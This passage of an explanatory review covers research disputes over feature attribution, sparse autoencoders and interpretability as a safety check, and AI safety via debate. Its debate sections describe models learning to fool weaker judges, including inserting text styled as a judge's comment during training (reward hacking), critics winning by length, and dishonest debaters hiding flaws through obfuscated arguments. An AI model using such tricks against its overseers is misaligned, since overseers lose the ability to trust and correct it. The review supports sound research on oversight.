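Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, or to push the output in the same direction. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven facts, such as age and number of earlier crimes. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. When the methods explained how a network had classified news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients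 and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Gradient usually matched SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input usually matched Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs conflicted with each other. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, while Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a reference point to the input. In the loan model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, SmoothGrad gives 2 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 10 if the path starts from zero. Much of the conflict therefore probably comes from different definitions of importance rather than from mistakes.

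People who use these methods do not seem to choose between them on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed another group of 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is worrying because a bank that keeps only the explanations it expected will not discover that its model relies on something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

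Later work has mostly traced the conflicts to their causes. *GRANITE* (2026) separates two of them. Methods differ in how they divide credit among inputs that act together, and in how they treat inputs that tend to occur together, such as age and savings. The paper offers a way to divide the data into regions where these differences matter less, so the methods agree more. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can give different results when a researcher changes its settings. In the loan example, changing the reference to someone with no job history and no savings would change SHAP's results from −8 and −1 to 2 and 10.

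Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because choosing a method means choosing which properties an explanation should have. They want researchers to report those choices alongside the scores. If they are right, the limit on average accuracy often doesn't apply here, because it covers only incompatible answers to the same question. But a person with a particular question can still get a wrong answer. For example, an applicant who asks what to change before reapplying needs to be told about the job, but would conclude from Gradient × Input that they should save money.

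Attributions can also differ because the models differ. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictions can get substantially different attributions, especially if one uses decision trees and the other a linear formula. This need not be an error either, since two models may use their inputs differently to make the same prediction.

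### Rewriting a network's activations

The dispute in alignment research is mostly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. A network's neurons produce numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers hoped at first to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons, where 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons have 499,500 such pairs.

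A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network they want to study and record its activations at one point. Each piece of text gives a list of n numbers, x.
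2. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. Each entry shows how active one "feature" is.
3. The decoder gives every feature j a fixed direction d_j, which is a list of n numbers. It adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity z_j, to get a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

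 L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

5. Researchers look at the passages that activate each feature most and describe what they have in common. They usually leave this to a language model, because there are too many features to read by hand.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activity of all the features, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Suppose one way of rewriting x has an error of 1 and a total activity of 10, while another has an error of 3 and an activity of 4. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 2 and 3.4, so training favours the first. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 6 and 5, so training favours the second. Some newer designs replace the second term with a fixed number of active features.

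In one of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) represented each list of 2,304 activations using between 80 and 320 of 73,728 possible features. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the original network uses it. Researchers expected features to have both properties if the SAE reconstructed the activations well with few features active, and most of the dispute over SAEs is about whether they do.

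### The tests of 2025

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's features are right. Several groups therefore tested whether SAEs help with a task that has known answers.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users who were asking a language model for help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, including new ways to disguise harmful requests and new harmless requests that looked dangerous. They expected the SAE to do better on the second set because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

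The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt chosen at random from the new set, it would score the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

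Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of on the original activations. It scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the new ones, because the SAE had discarded information needed for the classification.

The SAE did help the researchers find one flaw in the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and they noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. They removed the difference, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after these results and similar ones from other groups, although they still consider SAEs useful for exploring data.

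Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each dataset they chose the classifier that did best on a set of practice examples and measured it on fresh ones, first choosing from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE classifiers. The SAE classifiers did best on the practice examples for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average result on the fresh examples. SAE classifiers also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When some labels were wrong or the new examples differed from the old ones, a single SAE classifier did no better on average than an ordinary one.

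A follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly seemed to do well until the researchers compared them with a stronger ordinary method. Weak comparisons probably explain some earlier successes. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat a probe that could also use the whole prompt.

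The two sets of negative results are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both teams used Google's Gemma models and SAEs trained on them. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a model from Meta, with SAEs from another group. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting deception. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one laboratory's way of training SAEs.

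### Features that change with the random seed

A different kind of test compares two SAEs with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with the closest feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

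SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs didn't produce a complete set of features. With nine SAEs of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a researcher who trained only one SAE would have missed many meaningful features without knowing it.

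Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not the network's own set of features. The dispute is not quite about what is true, because two ways of dividing something up can differ without either being wrong, as when one map shows a country's postal districts and another its counties. But some researchers had hoped to check a model's safety by going through a complete list of the concepts it uses, and at most one of two different lists can be complete.

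### Readable features in a random network

The descriptions may also be less informative than they look. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on copies whose internal numbers had been replaced with random ones. The random copies had learned nothing and could not predict text.

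They then scored the features with a standard method, in which a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to judge whether the words marked in various passages are those where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control test, which used the trained network but gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so the network could not recognise any word.

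A random network still treats the same word in the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to, say, "bank". That feature is real, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features deeper in a trained network responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the random network's features stayed tied to one or a few words. Small trained networks also scored clearly better than small random ones.

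High scores on this test therefore can't show by themselves that an SAE has found learned concepts. Researchers who relied on the test shared this blind spot, as others had with the mesosome. Skeptics of the method exposed it by asking what a useless result would score.

### Stronger evidence in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues took this approach further by testing SAEs on artificial data, where the right features are known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. In the more realistic version, some features appeared much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, normally considered a fairly good result among researchers. But three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, called TopK, found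 43%.

When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the others found almost none. But Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features varied more between random starts than those of an older design, so no design is clearly the most trustworthy.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained SAEs on real language models with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values.

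| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly less damaging than it looks, because training could still rotate each direction in one of the partly random versions by up to 37 degrees. Even so, a researcher with only the scores would struggle to tell which SAE had been free to learn its features.

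Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a more encouraging result about random starts. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% in Paulo and Belrose, who studied different models and used a stricter rule for a match.

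Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often represented details such as fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and south-east. If this holds for larger models, a researcher could train several SAEs and trust the features that recur across them, provided that the SAEs do not all share a mistake.

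### Perhaps the neurons were readable all along

The most favourable claim of 2026 does not rely on SAEs. On October 15, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, published an essay arguing that most individual neurons make sense after all. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the main example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to the faces of some animals and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as an example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed shape, because it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

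By 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Using current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The essay's figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, with only 2% to 4% classed as not yet understood.

The sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way. The result depends much more on what counts as one meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*, considers it good work but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison. One of the essay's examples is a neuron that responded to "pr", some web addresses in code and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali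 when translated. That is an impressive discovery, but someone who searches long enough can find a common theme in almost any list. It would help to know how many neurons in a random network would pass the same test.

Other researchers were divided. Some at OpenAI called the essay a historic event. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% seem to contradict each other, but they probably measure different things. Someone could know what most of a model's parts represent and still have little idea how they work together.

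### What the researchers conclude

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Goodfire's *intentional design* recalls the essay's comparison of AI to a bus that people can't slow down but can try to steer. The argument for using interpretability to steer is that a deceptive AI could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal workings would be much harder. Anthropic said it aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

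Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, used to agree that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubts it. He grants that what a model writes can be misleading, but replies that evidence from its internals can be too. Current tools miss things, and nobody can measure how much, because there is no known correct description of a network to check the results against. It is also very hard to show that something is absent, since a researcher who has found no sign of deception in 99% of a network may have missed it in the remaining 1%. In response to Cammarata's essay, Nanda added that reading each neuron separately might not be enough, because a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks.

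He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one safeguard among several. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Three checks that each caught 90% of dangerous models would meet it if their errors were independent, because all three would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those models. If all three missed the same models, they would together catch only 90%. A check on a model's internal workings is therefore valuable mainly if it fails in different cases from checks on its behaviour, and it does not have to be more accurate than they are.

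Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the mechanistic approach more completely in 2025. They argued that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people rarely understand such systems by working up from the smallest parts. They would start from large-scale patterns in a network's activations and how these relate to its behaviour. Linear probes fit this approach quite well, since a probe tests for one concept across many neurons without showing how the network computes it.

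The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that people could reach most of the field's safety goals more easily without interpretability. It also questioned whether a full list of a model's features would show that the model is dangerous. For example, a feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would use a gun or to one that recognises guns in order to refuse a request.

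Potts (2025) gives the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Against the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand, he argues that engineers built them and can inspect every part, whereas biologists study systems they did not design. He answers the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful with examples such as a 2013 method for seeing what an image network responds to, which helped its inventors build a better one. His reply is convincing about AI research in general, though some of his examples count as interpretability only if the word covers any careful study of how networks behave.

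Potts concedes the most on safety, where he knows of no clear success for interpretability. When a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, neither step involved analysing the model's internal workings. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for later. Although he strongly defends the field and was one of the first to doubt Cammarata's essay, his practical advice is nearly the same as Nanda's.

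Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards problems that matter directly for AI safety, with experiments to show whether they are making progress. They describe the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The experiments give their work an outside check that an SAE's reconstruction score could not provide, though the change doesn't settle whether reverse-engineering is possible.

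### Sorting the dispute

These researchers disagree about several things at once, and only some of them bear on the reliability of existing results.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What falls if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons? | Answers | The main reason for building SAEs |
| Does a network have one true list of features? | Answers | Any claim to have listed them all |
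| Do readable descriptions show that the network learned a concept? | Methods | Findings that rest only on description scores |
| Is it best to start from a network's smallest parts? | Methods and worth | Plans to reverse-engineer whole networks |
| Can interpretability make very advanced AI safe enough to rely on? | Worth | No existing measurement, but much of the case for urgency |

The first question is the clearest dispute about answers. Researchers could make progress on it by agreeing in advance what counts as an unrelated concept. The answer may vary between networks or neurons, in which case neither side would be wholly right. If Cammarata is right about most neurons, SAEs could still be a convenient way to search a network, but the problem they solve would be smaller than their inventors thought.

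Other findings hold whichever side is right. A linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly in Google DeepMind's test, and that result holds whether the network stores "harmful intent" as one concept or as a mixture of hundreds. Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs with different random starts find partly different features, and so do Gerasimov and colleagues, who are more optimistic. Both sides accept that SAEs can reveal faults in a dataset, although Kantamneni and colleagues found simpler ways to do the same. Nobody claims to have fully explained how any leading model works.

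The disagreement about what to fund is the easiest to mistake for evidence against these findings. Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving SAEs a lower priority because they had concluded that other work would probably teach them more. They did not withdraw any result about what SAEs had found. The strong performance of the linear probe, itself an interpretability tool, also counts against reading the announcement as proof that interpretability results are false.

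A developer's claims about a model's safety may depend on either sort of finding. If a developer says that a probe caught nearly all the harmful requests in a test, an outsider can ask how similar the test was to real use, and someone else can repeat it. A claim that researchers looked inside the model and found no sign of deception depends on two questions still in dispute, which are whether they could recognise deception if they saw it and how much of the model they could read.

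## The dispute over debate as a way to supervise AI

Developers train AI systems partly by having people, or other AI systems, rate the systems' answers. This works badly when the raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system help the rater by arguing against the first. Researchers have since proved theorems about debate and tested it with human and AI judges, and their results seem to conflict.

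### How a debate works

A debate in the original proposal has four steps:

1. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides which one said the most that was true and useful.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge had not thought of the passport or the express service, but could easily weigh each point once a debater had raised it.

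This exchange leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali. The omissions don't matter if both debaters play well, because either would have raised a better objection if one existed. Similarly, a novice can judge fairly well which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score, without understanding the moves. Once training is over, developers can use Alice's first answer and skip the debate.

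The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honest debaters usually win and training favours honesty; otherwise, training teaches AI systems to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

Their own test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But neither debater could lie about a pixel. The honest debater's win rate also fell to 74.4% when the dishonest one did not have to commit to one false digit at the start.

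### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also worked out how hard a question a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the judge with a computer program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program can solve only fairly easy problems alone, but it can check the answers to harder ones if an AI system supplies a proof. In a debate about a yes-or-no question q, the answer is yes if

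there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. In words, Alice can win whatever Bob says. If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

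Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits are enough.

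The theorem assumes optimal play, which here means that Bob always knows which half is wrong. To know that, he may have to count all the primes himself. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, but a real AI system might never finish the count. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the last step.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit an honest opponent's limited computing power. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones, so that both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

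In one of Barnes's examples, Alice claims that a number x is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. But these tests don't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice splits the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One range does, but Bob has only a one in ten chance of picking it. If he picks another, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins.

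Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator":

1. Alice gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

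In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she is right only nine times in ten, because she can't find the factor either. She gains 0.1 each time she is right and loses 0.9 when she is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the flaw from Bob therefore doesn't help her if she can't find it herself.

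Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this in general without using vastly more computing power than the prover. However, the work grows very quickly with the number of claims at each step, so there must be only a few. They also need other assumptions to show that an honest prover wins:

- The AI system can answer every smaller claim in its own argument.
- The person who judges the last claim gets it right.
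- The argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims cast only limited doubt on the conclusion.

The third assumption rules out some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 20 claims to be true, and each has a 5% chance of being false. If no two can be false together, the conclusion is certain to be false. Now suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is only that most studies do. The conclusion would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being false.

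The new rules reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. This may make debate less useful, but it should not let a false argument through. Three later co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the proof.

A theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models to debate under these rules. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover often split a claim into others that had little to do with it. This result is weak evidence about larger systems, and Guan and Hou say it does not refute the theory.

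### Experiments up to 2024

Most early experiments used hard questions about short stories, with one right and one wrong answer to choose from. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers also saw quotations that supported each answer, and others saw the quotations plus a written argument for each side. The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

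The people who wrote these arguments could not reply to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose 16 judges for their skill and allowed five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

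Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges could see only the parts of the story that debaters chose to quote. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time under debate and 74% under consultancy. With AI experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference partly to the AI systems of the time, which were bad at arguing for a wrong answer.

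Debate between AI systems did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan and colleagues also hid the story from their judges, who were more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. Accuracy also varied less among the 21 human judges under debate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled some judges much more easily than others.

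In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that consultancy was too easy to beat in some of this work. The AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants defend the wrong answer, such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time. Arnesen, Michael and a colleague therefore trained a better judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Debate was the only method they tested in which this judge became significantly more accurate as the arguing AI systems got stronger.

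All these judges lacked access to the story or the time to read it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also published in 2024 by Kenton and colleagues, added problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could see in full but was less able to solve than the debaters. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than when a text was hidden, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

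### Experiments since 2025

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an AI debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, again used judges who could see the whole problem. One AI system solved a coding or logic problem, and a second said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In consultancy, the comparison method, the first system defended its own solution, so no system had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the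 five pairs of debater and judge, and made no significant difference for the other two.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is a plausible explanation of why debate helped, although five pairs are too few to establish it. Rounds of argument after the first criticism added nothing.

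These experiments used debate only to help a judge decide, but Irving and colleagues meant it mainly as a way to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model solved at most 72.6% of new problems. Its accuracy then fell as it learned to fool the judge, usually by adding text made to look like a comment from the judge or a critic. When a critic argued against each solution, the model reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

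In early trials, however, the critic learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

Two experiments from October 2026 used human judges again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and about half of their judges began with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing at random would have given about 50%, and more than half of the gain from debate only brought them up to that level.

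The other experiment tested whether rhetorical tricks work in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. But Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the trick. They also didn't test consultancy for comparison, so the tricks might work better without an opponent.

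### How far the designs explain the conflict

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | What debate was compared with | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (both) | Time to read the story | The same story and quotations, without arguments | No |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Consultancy, often for a wrong answer | With human experts |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Consultancy, often for a wrong answer | Yes |
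| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The text, or reasoning ability | Consultancy and the judge alone | Not consistently |
| Rahman and colleagues | Accurate beliefs | Consultancy | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Reasoning ability | Consultancy for the expert's own answer | In three of five pairs |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reasoning ability | Training with the judge alone | Yes, with word limits |
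| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | The judge's earlier answer, and consultancy | With human judges |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the judge could see. If the judge can't read the story, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passages that show it is wrong, and an opponent can reveal them. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no debate still saw quotations for both answers, so debate could add little. If the judge can see the whole problem, an opponent helps only by pointing out something the judge would miss.

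How well debate performs also depends on the kind of consultancy it is compared with. A judge who believes every consultant is right 50% of the time if consultants have to defend the wrong answer half the time. If consultants can defend their own answers, and these are right 70% of the time, the same judge is right 70% of the time. A debate that leads to the right verdict 65% of the time would beat the first kind of consultancy and lose to the second.

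Most of these results answer different questions, so they can be true together, and the limit on average accuracy does not apply to them. Two people who disagreed in 2024 about whether debate helps may both have been describing their own experiments correctly.

Some differences are harder to explain. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, even though both models were weaker than the debaters. These changes may be partly due to chance, since Claude's drop was not quite statistically significant and the team ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges.

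The clearest remaining disagreement is over whether the critic needs training too. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with less computation by generating many solutions to each of 28 problems and favouring those that the judge rated highest. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but also favouring the most effective criticisms added almost nothing. Yet when Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a critic that did not learn, they did no better than with no critic, and they concluded that the two must learn together. Full training may expose weaknesses in a fixed critic that choosing among existing solutions does not, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its substitute for training may be too mild to show the benefit of training the critic. Nobody seems to have tested both methods on the same problems with the same judge.

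### Supervising much abler systems

Researchers could accept all the figures from these experiments and still disagree about whether debate would work with AI systems much more capable than the judge, because the gaps in ability tested so far have been modest. In the mathematics experiment, the judge solved 66.7% of new problems by itself, and the best model trained by debate solved 74.7%. Elasky and colleagues report that in 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between overseers and stronger AI systems. Debate was the most successful for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

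Optimists can answer that a very persuasive liar would face an equally persuasive opponent. This helps only if the debater arguing for the truth has some advantage when both are equally skilled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade someone of a true or false claim. True claims had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI system than when it was a person, and that advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. These persuaders had no opponent, so the result bears only indirectly on debate.

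The theorems don't settle the dispute either, since they assume that the judge is right about the last and simplest claim. If people are consistently wrong about certain claims, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those. Better debaters would not solve this problem and might be quicker to exploit it. Carro and colleagues discuss using several different judges as a remedy. In their experiment, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly.

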